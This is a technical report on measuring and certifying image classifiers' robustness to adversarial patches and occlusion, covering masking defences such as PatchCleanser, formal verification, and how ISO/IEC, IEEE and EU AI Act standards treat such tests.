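Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a stronger guarantee for a modified classifier. It classifies many randomly rotated copies of an image and returns the class with the most votes. If one class wins by a wide margin, a small extra rotation cannot change the winner. In the ideal case, with angles drawn from a normal distribution,

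guaranteed angle = σ * Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the angles, p is a lower confidence bound on the winner's share of votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution. If σ is 10 degrees and p is 99%, the guarantee covers every rotation of up to 23 degrees, including one that an attacker chooses. Chance enters only through the estimate of p.

Real images complicate this, because rotating a picture twice does not give quite the same pixels as rotating it once by the total angle. Fischer and colleagues therefore bound the difference, and the strength of their guarantee depends on how they bound it. *TSS* (2020) describes a similar method for rotation and scaling. It checks many sampled angles and requires the guarantee at each to exceed the largest possible error between the sampled angles.

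The voting takes up to 10,000 runs of the network per image, according to *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022). The guarantee applies to the voting classifier, not to the original one. It covers rotation of the whole picture, so it does not protect against an attacker who repaints part of it.

### When conditions change or an attacker chooses them

A bound on failure probability from random sampling holds only for the distribution that the tester sampled. If no condition is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most w times the failure probability under the test distribution. For example, a bound of 1% becomes 5% if no condition is more than five times as common in use. The test gives no bound for conditions that the tester could never have sampled.

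Liang and colleagues trained patches on ordinary photographs of people, then tested them on new photographs of the same kind and on street scenes filmed from a car. The conditional success rate against PaliGemma 2-3B fell from 55.2% on the photographs to 15.4% on the street scenes, while the rate against Qwen3-VL-2B rose from 20.1% to 39.7%. A 95% interval around that 20.1% would run from roughly 16% to 25%, so sampling error cannot explain the rise. The task was finding people, not classification, but in both tasks a confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, not for a change in the kind of image.

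The other limit is that attackers do not choose at random. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the failures may be too rare to find or even have zero probability under the test distribution. For example, more random draws would make PatchMap's 39% success rate at random positions more precise, but would not bring it closer to the 84% at the worst position.

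## Accuracy that can be proved against every patch

A certificate is a proof that a particular system classifies a particular image correctly whatever patch the attacker uses within a given threat model. The proof covers patches that nobody has tried, which random sampling and failed attacks cannot do. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that have such a proof.

An attack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound:

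certified accuracy <= true robust accuracy <= robust accuracy under any attack

If a system has a certified accuracy of 60% and the strongest known attack leaves it with 70%, its true accuracy against the worst possible patch lies between the two. This holds only if all three figures are for the same images, system and threat model. Most certificates apply to a classifier combined with a defence, so they guarantee nothing about the classifier on its own.

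### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* introduced a defence that works with any image classifier. It covers parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, in order to hide the patch. The program does not know where the patch is, so it uses a set of masks at fixed positions. The defender chooses the set so that at least one mask completely covers any permitted patch, wherever the attacker puts it. The program then works as follows:

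1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify it each time. If all the predictions agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, find the most common label and list the masks that gave a different one.
3. Take each mask on the list, leave it in place and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If all these predictions match the label that the listed mask gave on its own, output that label.
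4. If no mask on the list passes, output the most common label from step 1.

If the first mask hides the patch, what remains is an ordinary picture with a blank square on it, and adding a second mask should not change the prediction. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks will hide it and probably change the prediction.

Testers calculate the certificates in advance, on clean images whose true class they know. They cover each image with every possible pair of masks in turn, including each mask paired with itself. The image has a certificate if the classifier predicts the correct class every time.

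To see why, suppose an image passes this check and an attacker then adds a permitted patch. At least one mask, G, covers the whole patch. With G in place, the patched image is identical to the clean one, so every prediction that uses G, alone or with a second mask, must be correct. The program therefore has no way to output a wrong label:

- In step 1, all the predictions would have to agree on the wrong label, but the prediction with G is correct.
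- In step 3, some mask B would have to give a wrong label that no second mask changes. Adding G to B gives the correct label, so the program rejects B.
- In step 4, the most common label would have to be wrong. G would then be on the list, and it would pass step 3, so the program would output the correct label before it reached step 4.

The proof holds for any pattern on the patch, however much the attacker knows. An image that fails the check may still withstand every patch.

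### 36 masks for a 224-pixel image

For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k mask positions along each side, *PatchCleanser* gives

stride = (n - p + 1) / k, rounded up

mask side = p + stride - 1

The stride is the distance from one mask position to the next. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch and six positions along each side, the stride is 193 / 6, rounded up to 33, and the mask side is 32 + 33 - 1 = 64 pixels. The left edges of the masks are at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160.

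A direct count confirms the formula. Along one side of the image, the patch can start at 193 different pixels. A 64-pixel mask covers the patch completely for 33 of these positions, so six masks can cover up to 198, which is enough for all 193.

The six positions along each side make 36 masks. Certification needs 36 predictions with one mask and 36 * 35 / 2 = 630 with two different masks, for a total of 666 per image. In use, a clean image often needs only the first 36, because those predictions usually agree.

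Using fewer masks saves time, but each one has to be larger. With four masks, the side of each mask would grow from 64 to 128 pixels. In tests on ImageNet with a vision transformer, the most accurate setting took 672 milliseconds per image and had a certified accuracy of 62.2%, while the fastest took 79 milliseconds and had a certified accuracy of 44.3%.

### The certificate as an occlusion test

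Calculating these certificates involves no adversarial pattern at all. The tester covers clean pictures with blank squares and counts errors, as in an accuracy-occlusion curve, but uses the worst arrangement of squares instead of the average:

certified accuracy = (1/N) * [sum over images i of the minimum of r_i(A, B) over all pairs of masks A and B]

Here N is the number of images, and r_i(A, B) is 1 if the classifier classifies image i correctly under masks A and B, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, one mask covers 8.2% of the image and two cover up to 16.3%, so a classifier must withstand much more than 2% occlusion to be certified against a 2% patch.

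Worst-case accuracy can be far below average accuracy. If each of an image's 666 predictions had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, average accuracy under the masks would be 99%, but all 666 would be correct for only about 1 image in 800. Real errors cluster on the same difficult images, so the gap is usually much smaller.

The colour of the masks can also affect the result, because of missingness bias. The proof holds for any fill that does not depend on the pixels underneath, so the defender can choose the one that the classifier handles best. Training on partly covered images helps too. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites a version of PatchCleanser whose classifier was trained on deliberately difficult masks. That version certified 64.9% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% in the original study.

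### Earlier proofs from small windows and strips

PatchGuard, which Xiang and colleagues introduced in 2020, limits how much of the network a patch can influence. It uses networks whose local features each draw on a small region of the image, such as 17 by 17 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a few of them. To change the result, those few features must contain unusually large values, which PatchGuard looks for and discards. However, restricting networks to small regions makes them less accurate on clean images.

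Another early method, smoothing over image strips, runs the classifier on one narrow vertical strip at a time and counts each prediction as a vote. Zhou and colleagues use 224 overlapping strips, each 19 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can touch at most 32 + 19 - 1 = 50 of them. Moving 50 votes from the true class to a rival closes a gap of 100, so an image has a certificate if the true class leads by more than 100 votes. For example, a patch could reduce a lead of 170 to 54 to no less than 120 to 104, but it could turn a lead of 160 to 64 into a loss of 110 to 114.

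The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, as reported in *PatchCleanser*. The attacker may place one square patch anywhere on the image. The two columns from 2020 are of historical interest.

| Dataset and patched area | Strip smoothing (2020, history) | PatchGuard (2020, history) | PatchCleanser, vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 1% | 92.1% / 82.3% | 95.2% / 89.0% | 99.6% / 97.5% |
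| ImageNette, 2% | 92.1% / 79.1% | 95.0% / 86.7% | 99.6% / 96.4% |
| ImageNette, 3% | 92.1% / 75.7% | 94.8% / 83.0% | 99.5% / 95.3% |
| ImageNet, 1% | 44.4% / 17.7% | 55.1% / 32.3% | 84.1% / 66.4% |
| ImageNet, 2% | 44.4% / 14.0% | 54.6% / 26.0% | 83.9% / 62.1% |
| ImageNet, 3% | 44.4% / 11.2% | 54.1% / 19.7% | 83.8% / 59.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 83.9% / 68.9% | 84.5% / 63.8% | 99.0% / 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 83.9% / 56.2% | 83.9% / 47.3% | 98.7% / 89.1% |

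The figures are much higher on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, because certified accuracy depends strongly on the number and difficulty of the classes. On the full ImageNet, PatchCleanser lowers clean accuracy by about 1 point from the 84.8% that the same transformer scores without it.

Part of the improvement since 2020 comes from better classifiers. Zhou and colleagues used a vision transformer for strip smoothing and achieved 70.3% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 41.0% certified accuracy against a 2% patch. PatchCURE (2024), a more recent masking method designed for greater speed, had 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified accuracy at the same patch size in *MRCert*'s tests.

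Certified accuracy falls as the permitted patch grows, so plotting it against patch size gives a provable counterpart to the success-area curve. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 46.1% with a 64-pixel patch (8.2% of the image) and 20.5% with a 112-pixel patch (25%).

### CertMask and the missing step

Lyu and colleagues report much higher figures for CertMask, including 75.5% on ImageNet with a 2% patch and 96.4% on CIFAR-10 with a 2.4% patch. Their program uses only one round of masking, with enough masks that at least k of them, usually six, cover any permitted patch. If all the predictions agree, it outputs the shared label. If not, it outputs the class that appears exactly k times, if there is one, and otherwise the most common class.

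Their theorems prove that the masks cover every patch k times, but not that the output is correct. Suppose six masks cover the patch, and the classifier correctly outputs "stop" for each of them. It also outputs "stop" for one other mask and "speed limit 45" for all the rest. "Stop" now appears seven times instead of six, so the program outputs the most common class, "speed limit 45", which is wrong. A patch can therefore beat the defence by fooling the classifier slightly less often.

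Without a proof for its output rule, CertMask's figures do not belong beside the certified accuracies in the table. They are closer to the results for merely detecting a patch, which requires correct predictions only under single masks.

Masking once is not necessarily faster either. For a 32-pixel patch, a 48-pixel mask and sixfold coverage, the formula from Lyu and colleagues gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, more than the 666 predictions PatchCleanser needs for certification.

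### Traffic signs: 60% proved, 86% measured

A certificate requires the classifier to recognise an object with large parts hidden, which is difficult for road signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, from November 2026, tests PatchCleanser on 2,000 German sign photographs with patches covering 2.4% of the image. With ordinary training, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit images in the test, because some masks hid the digits.

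The researchers then trained the same networks on images covered by random pairs of the defence's masks. In half the cases, they drew one of the two masks from the 16 nearest the centre. The defence and the certification procedure stayed the same, so the proof still holds. The small network in the table has five convolutional layers.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy, defended | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended |
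|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, ordinary | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Small network, masked images | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Masked training raised certified accuracy by more than 50 points and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points. With ordinary training, the defence made the networks slightly worse under attack because they misclassified the masked signs.

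The true robust accuracy of the defended ResNet-50 with masked training lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. Both bounds are loose. The upper bound comes from a weak attack that used 100 optimisation steps at one random position per image. The attack also targeted the classifier without its defence, so it was not optimised to get past the two rounds of masking. An adaptive attack that searched for the worst position would probably lower the upper bound.

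The lower end is loose because an image is not certified if even one of its 666 predictions is wrong, though that error would be hard to exploit. The attacker would need a patch that is hidden by one of the two masks involved and also fools the classifier under many other masks. The masks are also more than three times the area of the patch.

Using more and smaller masks could raise the lower end. For a 5-pixel patch on a 32-pixel image, the extreme case is 784 patch-sized masks, which would take 307,720 predictions per image. In *PatchCleanser*'s ImageNet tests, certified accuracy rose as the number of masks grew, then levelled off.

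It is also unclear which cues the retrained networks use when a mask hides the middle of the sign. They may use parts of the digits visible around the mask, or features of the scene that happen to correlate with certain signs in this dataset. Certification would count correct predictions based on either cue, but those based on the scene might not hold up on other roads. Testing the networks on signs from a different dataset would help show which cues they use.

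### Size, shape and number of patches

A certificate covers every pattern, colour and rotation of the patch, as long as all the altered pixels fit inside the permitted region. Testers therefore don't have to choose a range of transformations for the patch, but they still need one for the scene, because the proof does not cover fog, a new camera angle or a different sign.

The guarantee fails if a patch exceeds the size limit by even one pixel. With the 64-pixel masks described above, a patch 33 pixels wide could run from pixel 32 to pixel 64. The first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33, so neither covers the whole patch. A real sticker may also cast a shadow or blur into neighbouring pixels, so defenders need to assume a larger patch than they expect, although certified accuracy falls gradually as the assumed size increases.

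The permitted patch size is given in pixels, while a sticker is measured in centimetres. If a sign 60 cm wide filled the whole image, the 5-pixel patch in the traffic-sign study would correspond to a sticker about 9 cm wide. If the sign filled only half the image's width, the same patch would correspond to a sticker twice as wide.

A square mask also covers circles, stars and any other shape that fits inside the permitted square, but not a long strip of the same area. *PatchCleanser* handles strips with masks for six rectangles, from 5 by 224 to 224 by 5 pixels, which together can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image. For two patches, it uses pairs of masks instead of single masks, and certification requires correct predictions under every set of four masks. With 36 masks, there are 82,251 such sets. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 images from each dataset.

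| What the attacker may use | ImageNette | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One square of 1% | 96.6% | 68.2% | 92.6% |
| Any one rectangle of up to 1% | 91.8% | 49.8% | 82.6% |
| One square of 2% | 95.6% | 63.2% | 91.2% |
| Two squares of 1% each | 89.2% | 45.8% | 76.6% |

On ImageNet, certified accuracy drops by more than 17 points if the patch can be a non-square rectangle or two squares with the same total area.

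### Objects that a mask can hide

If an object is small enough to fit inside the permitted patch, at least one mask hides all of it, so a certificate would depend entirely on the background.

The masks can also hide almost all of a larger object. If a sign of 50 by 50 pixels is in the centre of a 224-pixel image, one of the 36 masks calculated above can hide 74% of it, and the worst pair hides 93% of it while covering only 14% of the image. The classifier has to name the sign correctly from the remaining 7% and the surroundings, although the permitted patch could hide at most 41% of the sign.

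A low certified accuracy on small objects may therefore reflect the size of the masks more than any weakness an attacker could use. Reporting certified accuracy by object size would show this. Cropping the image to the sign before classification would also help, but the proof would then have to cover the program that finds and crops the sign.

### Keeping the right answer among the top five

Some applications show the user several answers, such as a shopping app that lists the products most similar to a photograph. For these, a weaker guarantee called a top-k certificate may be enough. It proves that the true class stays among the k highest-ranked classes whatever the patch does. Zhou and colleagues calculate such certificates from the votes of image strips.

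Suppose all 224 strips vote for the true class and the attacker may use a patch 96 pixels wide. The patch can touch 114 strips, which leaves 110 safe votes for the true class. If the attacker gives all 114 votes to one rival, that rival wins, so no ordinary certificate is possible. But putting two rivals ahead of the true class would take at least 220 votes, so the true class always stays in the top two.

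Earlier methods compared the true class with one rival at a time and allowed each rival the full 114 votes. By that count, all 999 other ImageNet classes could overtake the true class at once, which made the guarantee worthless. Zhou and colleagues' method gave a top-2 certificate to all 2,365 ImageNet images they found with unanimous votes.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, their certified accuracy rises from 41.0% for the single top answer to 66.4% for the top five. On German traffic signs with a 2.4% patch, it rises from 30.1% to 66.8%. The top-five figure would be of little use to a car that acts on one answer. PatchCleanser cannot give top-k certificates because its proof relies on the masked predictions all agreeing on one label.

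### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

Certified detection guarantees that, for every permitted patch, the system either gives the correct label or issues a warning. This is easier to prove than a guarantee that the system always recovers the correct label. The simplest version warns whenever the prediction under any single mask differs from the prediction without a mask. If all the single-mask predictions on the clean image are correct, any patch that causes a wrong prediction will trigger a warning, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label. With 36 masks, certifying detection takes 36 masked predictions, compared with 666 for recovery.

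Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend this to images with some wrong masked predictions. Their method, HiCert, also warns when any masked prediction has confidence below a threshold, so it can certify an image whose wrong masked predictions all have low confidence. The mask that covers the patch gives either the correct label or a low-confidence wrong one, and both trigger the warning.

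The table gives their results on ImageNet with a 2% patch and a classifier whose clean accuracy is 82.5%. False alarms are warnings on clean images that the classifier labels correctly.

| Detection rule | Certified accuracy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 16.0% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| HiCert, threshold 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% |

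At the highest threshold, the system proves detection for nearly every image it classifies correctly, but it also raises an alarm on most of them. A system that raised an alarm on every image would be useless, yet its certified accuracy would be 82.5%. Certified detection should therefore be reported with the false alarm rate, and its figures are not comparable with those for recovery.

Warnings also require a way to handle the flagged images. A security checkpoint can send a suspicious case to a guard, but a driverless car may have no such fallback. An attacker could then disable the classifier by constantly triggering warnings.

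### Images that arrive already patched

Testers normally calculate certificates on clean images with known labels. The certified accuracy on this sample is only an estimate of the certified accuracy on new images. The 60.0% in the traffic-sign study comes from 2,000 images, which gives a 95% interval of about 58% to 62% for similar photographs.

A user might want a certificate for each picture as it comes in, when the true label is unknown and the picture may already contain a patch. PatchCleanser could be adapted to certify a picture when all the two-mask predictions match the prediction without masks, but *MRCert* proves that this check fails whenever a patch has changed the prediction on an otherwise certified image. The mask that covers the patch changes the prediction back, so the predictions disagree. The system may recover the correct label but can't certify it.

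MRCert solves this by using more masks:

1. If every pair of masks leaves the prediction unchanged, the program accepts that prediction. It issues a certificate if every set of three masks also leaves it unchanged.
2. Otherwise, the program looks for one mask after which no two further masks change the label, and outputs that label. It issues a certificate if there is a mask after which no three further masks change the label.
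3. If no such mask exists, the program assumes that there are several patches. It tries to recover a label but issues no certificate.

If the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every set of four masks, MRCert will correctly classify and certify every version of that image that contains one permitted patch. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images meet this condition for a 16-pixel patch and 15.6% for a 32-pixel patch.

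The researchers also attacked 500 ImageNet images with 16-pixel patches. Among the images on which the patch fooled the underlying classifier, MRCert output the correct label with a certificate for 35.1%. PatchCURE certified none of the images in this group, as the proof implies.

The additional guarantee reduces MRCert's ordinary certified accuracy, which was 39.5% on clean ImageNet images with a 32-pixel patch, about 14 points below PatchCURE's. Its certificates also guarantee only that the patch has not changed the answer, so MRCert can certify a wrong label if it would have misclassified the clean image.

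### Verifying the classifier itself

All these certificates apply to a classifier combined with masks or votes. Formal verification instead tries to prove a property of the original network by analysing its calculations.

A tester can check a classifier against a grey square of fixed size and colour that moves in whole pixels simply by trying every position. A 32-pixel square has 193 * 193 = 37,249 positions in a 224-pixel image. Formal verification becomes useful when the occluder can vary continuously, for example in colour.

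Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OccRob*, study occluders that can lie between pixels and take either one colour throughout or a different value at each pixel within a set limit. In one of their examples, a single-coloured block of 3 by 3 pixels makes a network read a 70 km/h sign as 30 km/h. Their tool works in three steps:

1. It represents the occluder as a few additional layers in front of the network. The inputs are the occluder's position, size and colour, and the output is the occluded image.
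2. It divides the possible occluders into smaller groups and starts with the wrong classes that the network is most likely to predict.
3. A solver searches each group for an occluder that changes the prediction. It either finds one or proves that none exists.

Unlike a sampling test, this search cannot miss a failure if it runs to the end. When the network fails, the search also gives the tester an occluded image as evidence.

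Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete even for single-coloured occluders, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. They tested six simple networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. These are far smaller than the classifiers in the table of certified accuracies.

An adversarial patch is harder to verify than a single-coloured occluder because the attacker chooses every pixel separately. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) draws the same distinction for simplified networks and identifies the single colour as a key reason the occluder is easier to verify. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) explains that each patch location is also a separate problem. For a 32-pixel patch, that means 37,249 problems per image.

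Approximate methods avoid the exact search. One of them, interval bound propagation, calculates layer by layer the range of values that each unit in the network could take under any patch. The ranges are wider than necessary, so the method often fails to find a proof, though any proof it finds is valid. In the comparison in *PatchCleanser*, a network trained for this method had a clean accuracy of 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and a certified accuracy of 30.8% against a patch covering 2.4% of the image, and the method could not handle ImageNet. Researchers are still looking for tighter approximations, as in *Robustness Verification against Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (2026), but certified accuracies on full-size photographs come mainly from masking and voting.

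## What standards ask for and what a report would have to state

Researchers who study adversarial patches call an accuracy "certified" when a proof covers every patch in the threat model. Regulators use the word for a product that an assessor has checked against a list of requirements. A laboratory test score is neither a proof nor an approval, although sales material could easily confuse the three.

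### Proof, test score and product certificate

| | Proved metric | Reported metric | Product certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 60% certified accuracy against a 2.4% patch | 50% robust accuracy under a named attack | A document stating that a product meets a regulation |
| Who produces it | Anyone who can run the check that the proof relies on | A laboratory that follows a prescribed method | An assessor with the authority to issue it |
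| What it establishes | No permitted patch changes these predictions to wrong ones | This attack had this effect on these images | The product met the listed requirements when the assessor checked it |

A classifier can have any one of these without the others. A research model with a certified accuracy of 60% is not a certified product. An assessor can certify a product that nobody has tested with patches if the requirements do not include such a test.

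A technical standard can prescribe how to measure something, set a minimum result, or both. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The robustness standards published so far mostly describe methods and let the user choose the minimum result.

### Standards already published

The engineering association IEEE (2023) publishes the standard closest to this subject, IEEE 3129-2023, on the robustness of image recognition services. It has been active since 2 June 2023 and contains test specifications and indicators for common corruptions (accidental degradations of an image) and adversarial attacks. IEEE also intends it for third-party laboratories that score individual products, so its results belong in the "reported metric" column. IEEE's public description does not mention patches, occlusion or covered area, so a buyer who reads that a service was tested to IEEE 3129 still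 has to ask whether the tests included partly covered images.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are writing a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives background and sets no requirements. Its European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1* (2023), sorts existing methods into statistical methods, formal methods, and empirical methods such as field trials.

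Part 2, published in August 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), covers formal methods, mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a stated requirement. According to its introduction, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a network keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it takes formal analysis. A formal check can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

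These three outcomes suit patch tests well. For the road-sign classifier with masked training and a double-masking defence, the proof covered 60.0% of the images and an attack left 85.7% correct. In the terms of Part 2, 14.3% of the images therefore have a counterexample and the remaining 25.7% are inconclusive. Reporting all three shares would prevent readers from assuming that an attacker can cause errors on all of the uncertified 40%.

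Part 2 also includes an example close to a patch test, which is checking whether a network would output a different label if the value of an arbitrary pixel changed. That pixel is the smallest possible adversarial patch, and it can be at any position. Checking a 32 by 32 pixel patch is the same problem with 3,072 free colour values at each position instead of 3. The formal methods listed in the standard's contents include solvers, abstract interpretation (which calculates ranges of possible values layer by layer) and model checking. The list does not include masking and voting defences, which produce most of the certified accuracies on full-size photographs.

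### The draft on statistical methods

Part 3 of the series, on statistical methods, is still a draft, so its wording may change before publication. ISO dated the text 8 December 2025. The voting stage closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO records in Serbia's catalogue, and ISO's own page lists the draft at the same stage.

The draft requires an organisation to describe where it will use the system and which disturbances the system should withstand, including their type, variability and intensity. The organisation then sets a threshold before the assessment and justifies it. Three of the draft's decision rules could apply to patches:

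| Quantity compared with the threshold | Closest patch measure |
|---|---|
| Drop in performance between normal and disturbed conditions | Attack gain |
| Percentage of test cases that fail | Attack success rate |
| Estimated probability that the network violates a property | Bound from random sampling |

In each case the system counts as robust if the result is below the threshold. The draft contains no numerical thresholds and tells the organisation to choose them based on the task, the context of use and good practice.

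Several other provisions in the draft would improve a patch test. Testers must examine disturbances separately where possible and in meaningful combinations, such as a patch seen at a steep angle in poor light. They may divide the results into regions, but must justify the division and compare each region with its own threshold. This would reveal poor results at a particular distance or angle that an overall average could obscure. The draft also describes "minimal pairs", two inputs that differ only in the property under test. A photograph with a grey patch and the same photograph with an adversarial patch in the same place form such a pair, so the draft's method already accommodates the occlusion control.

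The decision rules compare the measured value with the threshold but include no margin of error for the measurement. Suppose the threshold is a 20% failure rate and the laboratory uses 1,000 images. A classifier whose true failure rate is 21% would still measure below 20% about one time in five. A manufacturer who ran the test three times on fresh images and reported the best result would pass about half the time. A stricter rule would require the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below 20%, which allows at most about 178 failures in 1,000. It would also need to count every attempt.

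### A "slight perturbation" that covers a road sign

The December 2025 draft does not mention patches, occlusion or covered area. Its closest remark is that disturbances can consist of noise on "parts of" the input, or of other artefacts. It defines adversarial examples as inputs with "slight perturbations" that cause an incorrect response, and suggests measuring adversarial robustness as the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation".

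An opaque patch covers a small area but can change the brightness there a lot, so whether this definition makes sense depends on the distance measure. If "maximum perturbation" means the largest change to any pixel, a patch that turns black pixels white is the same size of perturbation whether it is 10 or 100 pixels wide. A limit of 8 brightness levels excludes both patches, but raising the limit to 255 to include them also allows the attacker to repaint the entire picture.

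Straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, mixes area with contrast. A 50 by 50 pixel patch that changes every colour value by half of the brightness range is as far from the original as a 25 by 25 pixel patch that changes every value by the full range. Counting changed pixels distinguishes those two patches, but the count is the same for 2,500 pixels scattered over the image as for a solid 50 by 50 square.

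A standard can keep the phrase "misclassification under a fixed maximum perturbation" if it defines the permitted change as a region. For example, the standard could specify a threat model that allows "any pixel values inside one square of up to 32 by 32 pixels, at any position in a 224 by 224 image".

The draft gives little guidance on how strong the attack should be. It names the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many. It sets no minimum number of steps or restarts and does not require the attack to be adapted to a defence. Since an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness, a laboratory that uses a weak attack will report a lower failure rate and is more likely to pass the product. A patch standard would have to specify the attack as carefully as the classifier.

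### The European duties and their dates

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk uses include some in law enforcement, hiring and critical infrastructure. The article does not set a maximum failure rate, but providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and the metrics used in the accompanying instructions for use. It also asks the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) examines this provision and compares the law's terms with those of machine-learning research.

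These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, and gave the late preparation of standards as one of the reasons. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The dates now depend on how the Act classifies the system:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as remote biometric identification
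- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I.

Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

A sign classifier built into a car would mostly fall under the EU's vehicle-approval laws rather than the AI Act. Lawmakers are meant to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws. So even a finished AI Act standard for patches would not automatically apply to the stop sign, the best-known patch example. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into the same group as vehicles, which affects cameras on factory equipment.

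### European standards still in progress

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law. Once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects for which the Commission has requested standards from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC.

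| Document | Subject | Latest recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published in July 2026, cited in October |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft sent out for comment and voting on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Assessing conformity | In development in July 2026 |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
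| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began on 4 August 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that EN 18286 is the first of these standards to be finished. It covers how a company manages and documents its work. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that the standard gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. The standard therefore gives no presumption on robustness. A company could follow it and record every patch test carefully without reaching any particular score.

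The robustness standard has had a slower start. In May 2025 a single project covered accuracy and robustness together, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards body DIN. DIN now lists robustness as a separate part that began on 4 August 2026, less than 16 months before the first high-risk duties apply. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary rule that lets an AI standard skip its final vote if the earlier consultation ends positively. Comments from that consultation are then held for the next version. If the rule applied to the robustness standard, the first version could be published unchanged even if a commenter pointed out that its definition does not fit patches.

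Dividing these subjects among separate standards is a particular problem for patches. The summary of the cybersecurity draft in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* includes inputs designed to make a model err, which covers adversarial patches. Accidental occlusion seems to belong under robustness, and its effect on ordinary test scores under the computer-vision draft that appears in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). But calculating conditional success requires testing the grey patch and the adversarial patch on the same images, and separate teams working under separate standards may use different ones. The draft ISO/IEC text avoids this division by treating resistance to attacks as one kind of robustness.

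Until these standards exist, providers can use official guidance, such as the non-binding guides from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* summarises the agency's advice on accuracy, which includes choosing metrics that suit the intended purpose and the risks, accompanying them with suitable statistical evaluations, and keeping all of a model's metrics in one place.

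Some high-risk systems will also need an outside assessor. The European Union amendment introduced codes that define which kinds of AI an assessor may examine. One code covers systems that process images and video, but it does not specify a patch test.

### What the HEART library records

Software tools can influence how people test models before any standard does. IBM's HEART library contains attacks for testing vision models, each with a "card" describing it. The *Patch Attack* card explains how patches work, which data and models the attack accepts, and why it may fail. It includes a table of two example runs on a classifier for aerial photographs of disasters.

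| Images | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy under attack | Drop | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81.67% | 66.67% | 15.0 points | 284 seconds |
| 100 | 78.17% | 72.17% | 6.0 points | 528 seconds |

Both rows use the same model, dataset and named attack, yet accuracy drops more than twice as much in the first. IBM provides the table to help users plan computing time, not to report robustness, but it still shows how little a table of accuracies may reveal.

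| Condition | In the card's table? |
|---|---|
| Date, dataset, model and number of images | Yes |
| Device, memory and running time | Yes |
| Accuracy before and under attack | Yes |
| Attack program | Only as "PGD" |
| Patched area, shape and position | No |
| Range of rotations, sizes and lighting | No |
| Optimisation steps and restarts | No |
| Targeted or untargeted goal | No |
| Result with a neutral patch | No |
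| Confidence interval | No |

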